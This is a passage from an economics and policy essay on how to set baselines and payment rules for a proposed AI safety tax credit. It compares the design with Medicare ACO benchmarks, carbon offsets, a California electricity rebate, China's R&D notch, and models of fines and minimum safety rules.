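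The developers could also agree to spend little, a danger that Shleifer recognised. If all five cut their safety spending by $50m, every baseline falls by $50m and nobody's credit changes. American competition law would probably forbid an explicit agreement, but five companies that can see each other's spending may not need one. Using figures from a year before the credit began would prevent this, but the benchmark would go out of date.

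If the benchmark measures results instead of spending, it also discourages developers from helping each other. If developer A finds a cheap way to make models refuse dangerous requests and publishes it, its rivals' test scores rise, A's baseline rises with them, and A loses part of its reward. This would work against ARI's condition that developers publish their findings. The problem is smaller with a spending benchmark, because a free technique doesn't make rivals spend more.

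Differences in size also create a difficulty. A start-up whose whole research budget is $40m can't reach a $55m benchmark, while a giant might reach it easily. The government could set the benchmark as a share of each company's research budget instead. A's and B's average share last year was 5.5 percent, which gives each of them a baseline of $82.5m this year. A would earn $6.9m and B nothing. Shleifer's more general answer is to estimate statistically how costs depend on features that companies can't change, and to set each company's benchmark from that estimate. With five developers, there would be very little data for this estimate, even with only two such features.

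### Forecasting the baseline

A projected baseline starts from a past level and adds expected growth. If g is the growth rate and t is the number of years since the starting point, it is

L × (1 + g)^t.

With growth of 20 percent, A's baseline this year would be $120m and B's would be $12m. A would earn nothing and B would earn $12m. If the government fixes the forecast in advance, a developer can't raise this kind of baseline by doing well.

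Since 2024, the Shared Savings Program has included a projection in its benchmark updates. Under eCFR's *Accountable Care Prospective Trend (ACPT)* (2026), CMS fixes a growth rate at the start of an ACO's agreement and uses it in each annual update. *Prospective Trends in the Medicare Shared Savings Program* (2025), by the ACOs' trade association, NAACOS, says the projection makes up one third of the update, and observed national and regional growth make up the rest.

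The projection can be badly wrong, and CMS has already had to limit the error. For agreements that start from 2027, the projected rate can't be more than 1 percentage point below or 1.5 points above observed national growth. CMS is applying the lower limit to earlier agreements too, and delayed its 2025 payment calculations to November 2026 to do so. If CMS projects 4 percent, and national and regional costs both rise by 6 percent, a $12,000 benchmark goes up to $12,640. The lower limit raises the projection to 5 percent and the benchmark to $12,680. Using observed growth alone would have given $12,720.

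A forecast of AI safety spending would be far less reliable than one of health care costs, which have decades of data and don't usually double in a year. If a government projected growth of 20 percent a year and spending without the credit would have grown 50 percent a year, then after five years the baseline would be a third of the true counterfactual. A limit tied to observed growth would help, but it would bring back some of the ratchet, because one large developer could affect the industry's safety spending noticeably more than one accountable care organization (ACO) affects national health spending.

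Carbon markets have begun to set projections strictly on purpose. Article 6.4 of the Paris Agreement created a UN-run crediting mechanism that replaces the Clean Development Mechanism, and its supervisory body adopted a standard for baselines in 2025. A project's baseline must be lower than its expected emissions under business as usual and must become stricter over time. The mechanism's rules allow three starting points:

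- the best available technology that is economically feasible and environmentally sound
- an ambitious benchmark, at least as strict as the average of the best-performing comparable activities
- existing or past emissions, with a downward adjustment

When a baseline is set stricter than the forecast, a project earns no credit for the first part of its reduction, even if that part is real. The equivalent for safety would be to forecast that A will spend $90m and set its baseline at $100m. I would use this approach for tradable safety credits, where a bad credit permits more risk elsewhere, but not for a tax credit, where too strict a baseline can end the incentive.

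### Comparing with a control group

Instead of forecasting, a government could wait and see what similar companies did without the reward. The reward would then be

c × max(0, S − C),

where C is what the comparison group spent in the same year, after an adjustment for size.

Some forest offsets already base their baselines on similar land outside the project. Under one of Verra's methods for better-managed American forests, the project matches its land with plots from the US government's national forest inventory that are similar in features such as region, forest type and existing timber. Surveyors measure both again later. If the project's trees have stored 3 tonnes of carbon per hectare and the matched plots have stored 2, the project earns credits for 1 tonne per hectare. Nobody has to predict timber prices, because a rise in prices affects logging on the matched plots too. The method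 can still fail if the landowner knows something the inventory doesn't record, such as that they never intended to cut the trees.

A comparison group is appealing for AI because it would account for shocks that affect all developers. If news of a serious incident led them all to buy more monitoring, the baseline C would rise and the credit would not pay for that reaction.

There are only a handful of frontier developers, and they differ so much in size, products and beliefs about risk that there may be no good match for any of them. Even if they were similar, the average of such a small group would be unreliable. Suppose the yearly change in a developer's safety spending typically varies by 40 percentage points either side of the average. The error in the group's average change would typically be less than 2 points with 500 companies, but about 18 points with five. For a developer that spends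 $100m, an 18-point error is $18m, while the credit causes only $25m of extra work in the running example.

Companies in the comparison group must not receive the reward themselves. Under a national tax credit, only foreign companies would meet that condition, and they face different laws. Developers also affect one another. If the credit lets one developer hire safety researchers away from a company in the comparison group, that company's spending falls. The developer's reward then rises twice, once because its own spending went up and once because the baseline went down.

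A government could get around the shortage of companies by randomizing which kinds of work earn the credit. It might list twenty kinds of safety work, give the credit to a random ten for the first three years, and compare the two halves within each developer. Developers would surely shift some work from the uncredited half to the credited half, or at least relabel it, which would exaggerate the credit's effect. This would still be a better test than comparing five companies, though it is more useful for judging the whole credit than for setting one developer's baseline.

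### Developers with no history

A new developer has no past spending to use as a baseline. Suppose Developer D spends $200m on research in its first year, $20m of it on safety. If the government treats its missing history as zero, D earns $5m. If the government then freezes the baseline at zero, D earns credit on all its safety spending for as long as the scheme lasts, while established rivals get paid only for increases. The common benchmark of $55m gives D nothing. A benchmark of 5.5 percent of research spending seems more sensible, giving D a baseline of $11m and a credit of $2.25m.

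D might also be new only on paper. The Shared Savings Program treats a new ACO as a returning one if it meets certain criteria, and gives it the savings record of the ACO that most of its members came from. This rule covers cases that a common-ownership rule would miss, such as a group of employees who leave to found their own company.

The rule uses savings per patient, so a small ACO can inherit a large one's record. A safety credit would also have to pass on a share of research rather than a dollar amount, since D could never match A's $100m. If most of D's safety researchers came from A, D would inherit A's 10 percent share, giving it a $20m baseline and no credit. If most came from B, D would inherit a 1 percent share and earn $4.5m. Inheritance would therefore discourage start-ups from hiring from the developer with the stronger safety record, so I would keep it for cases where a whole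 team or a model moves to the new company.

Alternatively, the government could start a new developer on the benchmark and gradually bring in the developer's own history. In 2026, ACO REACH gives history a weight of 55 percent for new entrants and 60 percent for standard ACOs. D's baseline might depend entirely on the 5.5 percent benchmark in the first year, then give D's own past a weight of one quarter in the second year and one half from the third. The ratchet would take effect as D's history gained weight, so D would still have some reason to keep its early spending low.

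From 2027, Medicare will go further and give a higher benchmark to ACOs that recruit doctors and patients who are new to this kind of care. According to National Law Review, the adjustment is 5 percent of the unadjusted benchmark, multiplied by the ACO's share of new growth. With a $12,000 benchmark and a share of one half, that is $300 per patient. CMS has a clear reason to want more participants, but a government paying for AI safety may not, because a generous baseline for new developers also makes it cheaper to enter the AI race.

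## How the payment rule changes incentives

The same baseline can give a developer a strong incentive or none at all, depending on how the payment rule treats spending below it. Suppose the government sets a common baseline of $70m and offers a 25 percent tax credit on spending above it. A tax credit normally stops at zero, so developers pay no penalty for spending less than the baseline. Developer A, which spends $110m, earns $10m. Developer B, which spends $60m, earns nothing, and would still earn nothing if it raised its spending to $69m.

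A two-sided rule also charges developers for a shortfall. The formula loses its "max" and becomes

payment = c × (S − B),

where B is the baseline. Developer B now owes $2.5m. If it raised its spending to $69m it would owe only $250,000, so every extra dollar saves it 25 cents, which is exactly what an extra dollar earns Developer A.

### Charging for shortfalls

The two-sided payment equals c × S minus c × B. c × S is a flat credit, and c × B is a fixed charge that doesn't depend on how much the developer spends this year. Moving a fixed baseline up or down therefore changes only who pays whom.

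| Rule and benchmark | Developer A | Developer B | Net cost to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided, $70m | +$10m | $0 | $10m |
| Two-sided, $70m | +$10m | −$2.5m | $7.5m |
| Two-sided, $85m | +$6.25m | −$6.25m | $0 |
| Two-sided, $100m | +$2.5m | −$10m | −$7.5m |

A two-sided rule makes a wrong baseline much less harmful. The developer in the earlier example would spend $100m on safety without a reward and $125m with one. If the baseline is set at $130m, a one-sided credit doesn't lead it to do any additional work. Under a two-sided rule with the same baseline, it would owe $7.5m if it spent $100m but only $1.25m if it spent $125m. The extra work costs the developer about $3.1m more than it is worth to the developer, but reduces what it owes by $6.25m, so it does the work.

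A two-sided rule also removes the profit from alternating high and low years, though the ratchet effect remains. The developer in the earlier example, which switched between $100m and $20m, would have to pay back each $20m credit in the following low year.

The fixed charge has to be affordable. A start-up that spends $4m of its $40m research budget on safety would owe $16.5m under the $70m benchmark. It might close or move abroad unless the benchmark depended on company size.

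Participation must also be mandatory. With a benchmark of $85m, Developer B would save $6.25m by leaving. The government would then pay A $6.25m, collect nothing, and no longer give B any reason to spend more. A voluntary two-sided scheme therefore ends up much like a one-sided one, except that some developers will join expecting to beat the benchmark and then miss it.

A five-year randomised Medicare trial provides some evidence about who stays when a scheme becomes voluntary. J-PAL's *Voluntary Regulation* describes the trial, which covered hip and knee replacements in 171 metropolitan areas. Hospitals assigned to the new scheme received one preset payment for a whole sequence of related services instead of a separate payment for each. They all had to take part at first, but after two years half of them could leave.

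*Voluntary Regulation* (Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2021) found that hospitals were more likely to stay in the scheme once it became voluntary if they could increase their revenue without changing anything. Hospitals that had changed their behaviour a lot while the scheme was compulsory were also more likely to stay, which is the kind of selection a government would want. On balance, the paper estimated that the voluntary version made wasteful payments to hospitals and left society worse off than the status quo, although better designs could have avoided much of the waste.

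A government can't rely on a voluntary program to attract those with the most to gain from changing. *Selection and Causal Effects in Voluntary Programs* (Gupta, Martinez and Navathe, 2023) studied another voluntary Medicare reform for surgery. It found that the reform's effects varied considerably between participants, but found no evidence that those with the most to gain were the ones that joined.

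Congress could make a two-sided safety rule compulsory by writing it into tax law. This would in effect tax developers that spend little on safety, and it would face the political objections that led Eyal-Cohen and Arbel to prefer rewards.

### A notch in California's electricity bills

The entry condition in the ARI example creates a notch, where the reward jumps at a threshold. California used a notch to save electricity in the summer of 2005, giving households 20 percent off their summer bills if they used at least 20 percent less than in the previous summer.

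Suppose a household used 3,000 kilowatt-hours last summer and pays 15 cents for each. If it cuts its use to 2,400, it gets a $72 discount on its $360 bill, but if it uses 2,401, it gets no discount. A household that expects to use 2,900 would have to save another 500 kilowatt-hours to receive anything.

Ito (2015), in *Asymmetric Incentives in Subsidies*, measured how much electricity the discount saved. Only households that had opened their electricity account by a cutoff date in 2004 qualified. Nobody knew about the 2005 programme until that spring, so households couldn't have timed their opening date to qualify. The utilities enrolled everyone who qualified. Ito compared customers of one large utility, Southern California Edison, who opened accounts in the 90 days before the cutoff with those who opened them in the 90 days after.

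| Southern California Edison, 2005 | Coast | Inland | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on electricity use | About zero | −4% | |
| Discounts paid | $9.4m | $1.3m | $10.6m |
| Estimated saving (million kilowatt-hours) | 9.9 | 50.6 | 60.5 |
| Discounts per kilowatt-hour saved | 94.5 cents | 2.5 cents | 17.5 cents |

About 88 percent of the money went to the coast, where the discount had almost no effect. Saving a kilowatt-hour cost more than the utility's average cost of supplying one, which was 13.4 cents, and administration and advertising raised the cost of saving one to 24.1 cents.

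Inland summers are hot, so people there could save a lot of electricity by using their air conditioners less. Many coastal households rarely used one and had no easy way to cut their electricity use by a fifth. Inland households also had lower incomes, and Ito found larger effects where incomes were lower. The inland savings lasted through at least the summer of 2008, which lowers their cost to about 0.9 cents per kilowatt-hour.

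Even inland, most of the saving came from households near the 20 percent target. Those far from it barely responded, which Ito calls a "giving-up" effect. Developer B is in the same position when it is far below a one-sided benchmark.

Many of the discounts rewarded cuts in electricity use that happened by chance. Between the summers of 2003 and 2004, when there was no discount, 14.3 percent of households cut their use by more than 20 percent. The summer of 2004 was cooler than the one before, but 6.8 percent of households made a cut that large between 1999 and 2000, even though 2000 was warmer than 1999. In E&E News' *Calif. program subsidized more efficient energy use for both rich and poor*, Ito gives the example of a household that used less electricity because it travelled this year but not last year.

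Safety budgets probably vary more from year to year than household electricity use. Suppose a developer's safety spending doesn't grow on average but typically rises or falls by 40 percent a year. If those changes follow a bell curve, spending will rise by at least 20 percent in about three years out of ten without any reward. A developer can also control its budget much more precisely than a household can its electricity use, so it is more likely to aim for the threshold and stop there.

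China's experience is more favourable to notches. Under a policy that began in 2008, companies recognised as high-tech pay 15 percent tax on their profits for three years, instead of 25 percent, according to International Tax Review's *Tax to the aid of innovation and entrepreneurship in China*. To qualify, companies must spend a minimum share of their sales on research. A company with $100m of yearly profit would save $10m a year.

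Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) found in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* that some companies reached the minimum by relabelling administrative costs as research. In the published version, Chen and colleagues report that the policy significantly increased reported research, of which relabelled costs made up 24.2 percent. Their simulations still suggest that notches work better than tax credits when relabelling is common. A likely reason is that under a notch, a company gains nothing by relabelling more than it needs to reach the minimum, whereas a credit pays for every relabelled dollar.

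That could be an advantage for AI safety, where relabelling is easy. But the threshold has to be stricter than the one in the ARI example, which a developer could pass by relabelling very little.

### Minimum standards and repayment

A government could refuse to pay any reward until a developer meets a minimum standard. This would stop a developer from collecting money for safety research while releasing models without basic safeguards. Haykel wants to make the ARI credit conditional on a public safety framework with eight required elements, including security protocols, human oversight and incident response procedures.

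The condition works only if the reward exceeds the cost of meeting it. Suppose compliance costs $4m a year. With a 25 percent credit on spending above last year's, Developer B would earn $12.5m and comply. Developer A would earn only $2.5m, so it would forgo the credit and lose its incentive to spend more. A legal requirement would apply to both developers, whether or not they wanted the credit. A standard that only decides who gets paid works best if it is cheap to meet or paired with a credit large enough to make compliance worthwhile.

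Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose that developers repay the credit after a serious incident, which makes the credit less valuable to developers with risky models. Suppose an incident cancels the last three years of credits. A developer with a 10 percent chance of an incident each year has about a 73 percent chance of keeping what it earns, so a 25 percent credit is worth about 18 cents per dollar spent, ignoring interest. With a 40 percent yearly chance, the credit is worth about 5 cents. The riskiest developer therefore has the weakest incentive to do ordinary safety work, though it has a strong incentive to do work that quickly makes an incident less likely.

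Repayment also encourages concealment. A developer that has collected $30m over three years loses all of it by reporting an incident. If it hides the incident and has a 20 percent chance of being caught, its expected loss is $6m. To make hiding unprofitable, the government would have to take at least $150m from a developer it caught, including the $30m repayment. If developers that report promptly repay only half, $75m is enough, but they then have less reason to prevent incidents.

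Hiding a serious incident could already break the law in California and the European Union, but it is harder to punish a developer for failing to look for one. According to Casar's office, Anthropic missed an incident for about three months. A repayment rule would have given the company a financial reason not to search for it. The government could waive repayment for incidents that a developer finds itself and reports before anyone outside the company is hurt. It could also pay a higher credit rate for monitoring.

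### Caps and the life of a baseline

A cap limits the cost to the government but removes the incentive to spend more once a developer reaches it. With a benchmark of $70m and a cap of $5m, Developer A reaches the cap when it spends $90m. If it would have spent $90m without the credit, the whole payment is a windfall. Paying 10 percent on spending above $90m would give A a total of $7m for spending $110m and keep some incentive to spend more.

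A cap on charges under a two-sided rule also removes the incentive for small spending increases among the developers that spend least. If no developer can owe more than $5m, one that spends less than $50m on safety gains nothing from a small increase. The government would have to accept this to protect small companies from charges they can't afford.

How long a baseline stays fixed also matters. Suppose the government repeatedly fixes the baseline for a set number of years, then resets it to the developer's average spending over those years. The table shows a developer that stays above its baseline, with a 25 percent credit and a 10 percent interest rate. The last column assumes that the developer spent $100m before the credit began and would have increased its spending by 20 percent a year without the credit.

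| Years the baseline stays fixed | Effective credit rate in the first year | Effective credit rate in the last year | Windfall in the last year of the first period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 2.3% | $5m |
| 3 | 7.9% | 4.3% | $18m |
| 5 | 12.1% | 6.0% | $37m |
| 10 | 18.5% | 9.6% | $130m |

A ten-year baseline gives a much better incentive than a one-year baseline, but it also creates an enormous windfall. A benchmark that rises on a published schedule could reduce the windfall without weakening the incentive.

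Developers also have to believe that the government will leave the baseline alone. A future Congress that sees a $130m windfall may decide to reset the baseline early. If developers expect that, they will hold back their spending from the start, almost as much as they would if the baseline moved every year.

### Developers with no taxable profit

A developer that owes no tax can't use an ordinary credit right away. If it can save the credit for five years, 25 cents of credit is worth about 15.5 cents today at 10 percent interest. If it never makes a profit, the credit is worth nothing. An ordinary credit therefore gives an established technology company a stronger incentive than it gives a start-up doing the same work.

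With a refundable credit, a developer that owes no tax receives cash from the government. This restores the full 25 cents but makes false claims more attractive, since a company with no real business could apply for money. With a transferable credit, the developer sells the credit to a company that owes tax. If the buyer pays 90 percent of the face value, the developer gets 22.5 cents and the buyer keeps 2.5 cents of public money.

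Refundability matters even more under a two-sided rule. If a loss-making developer has to pay charges in cash but can't use the credits it earns, it loses money by falling short of the baseline but gains nothing by beating it.

### Subsidies, audits and fines

A government could also use fines or audits instead of paying for safety. Tsoy compares these options in the model of an AI provider and the firms that build products on its system. When the firms do some of their own safety training, the total amount of effective safety training is proportional to

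(b/λ)^(1/(1 + β)).

Here b measures how much the firms lose from accidents that more training could prevent, λ is their cost per unit of safety training, and β measures how quickly accidents become rarer with more training. A 25 percent subsidy to the firms multiplies λ by 0.75, which has the same effect on safety as fines that raise b by a third. If β is 1, either policy increases effective safety training by about 15 percent.

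Subsidies raise companies' profits but cost public money. Fines and audits need no extra public funding in the model, but they reduce profits, which may slow AI adoption. If audit requirements are too strict, a company may leave the market.

The effect of a subsidy also depends on who receives it. As long as the firms do some safety training themselves, they cut it back by as much as the provider adds, so the total stays the same. A subsidy to the provider therefore increases total safety only if it leads the provider to do so much training that the firms stop doing their own. The ARI credit could have a similar problem because it would go to developers of frontier models, whose additional safety spending might not make the final products any safer. A subsidy could still help when the industry fails to pay collectively for the provider's training. Tsoy suggests that higher taxes on the companies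 could cover part of the cost.

The model excludes catastrophic risk and assumes perfect enforcement, and both simplifications probably make fines look more effective than they are. A company can't pay a fine larger than everything it owns, so a fine may do little to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt the company anyway.

Tsoy finds that minimum safety rules never reduce investment in safety. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, reach a different conclusion. In their model, a provider brings a system up to some level of safety, and a specialist then adapts it for a particular use and can make it safer. In the simplest example, revenue equals the final safety level, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The results below assume that the two companies always split the revenue equally.

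| Minimum safety rule | Safety added by the provider | Final safety | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 for the provider, 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

When a rule applies only to the specialist, the provider knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 whatever happens, so it leaves all the work to the specialist. Final safety is slightly lower than with no rule. Laufer and colleagues prove that, when safety is the only attribute in their model, some weak rule for the specialist backfires whenever both companies get a share of the revenue.

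Each company would be better off if both did more safety work, but without a payment rule neither can trust the other to do its part. Suitable rules for both make the product safer and raise both companies' profits.

In Tsoy's model, a weak rule for the downstream firms changes nothing, and a strict one raises safety if the companies stay in the market. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' results to their simpler cost formula and to their not modelling competition and bargaining directly. But their model does include bargaining over how to split revenue, and the timing of that bargaining may matter more. The companies in their model agree on the split before the provider invests, so the provider keeps its share even if it then neglects safety. In Tsoy's model, the companies negotiate the fee after the provider has invested, so a provider that leaves more safety work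 to the firms gets a lower fee.

If bargaining comes first, a government that attaches a safety standard to a credit should apply the standard to both the model's developer and the companies that build on the model. Even then, the comparison with Laufer and colleagues is imperfect, because their rules are compulsory, while a company can avoid a credit's conditions by not claiming the credit.
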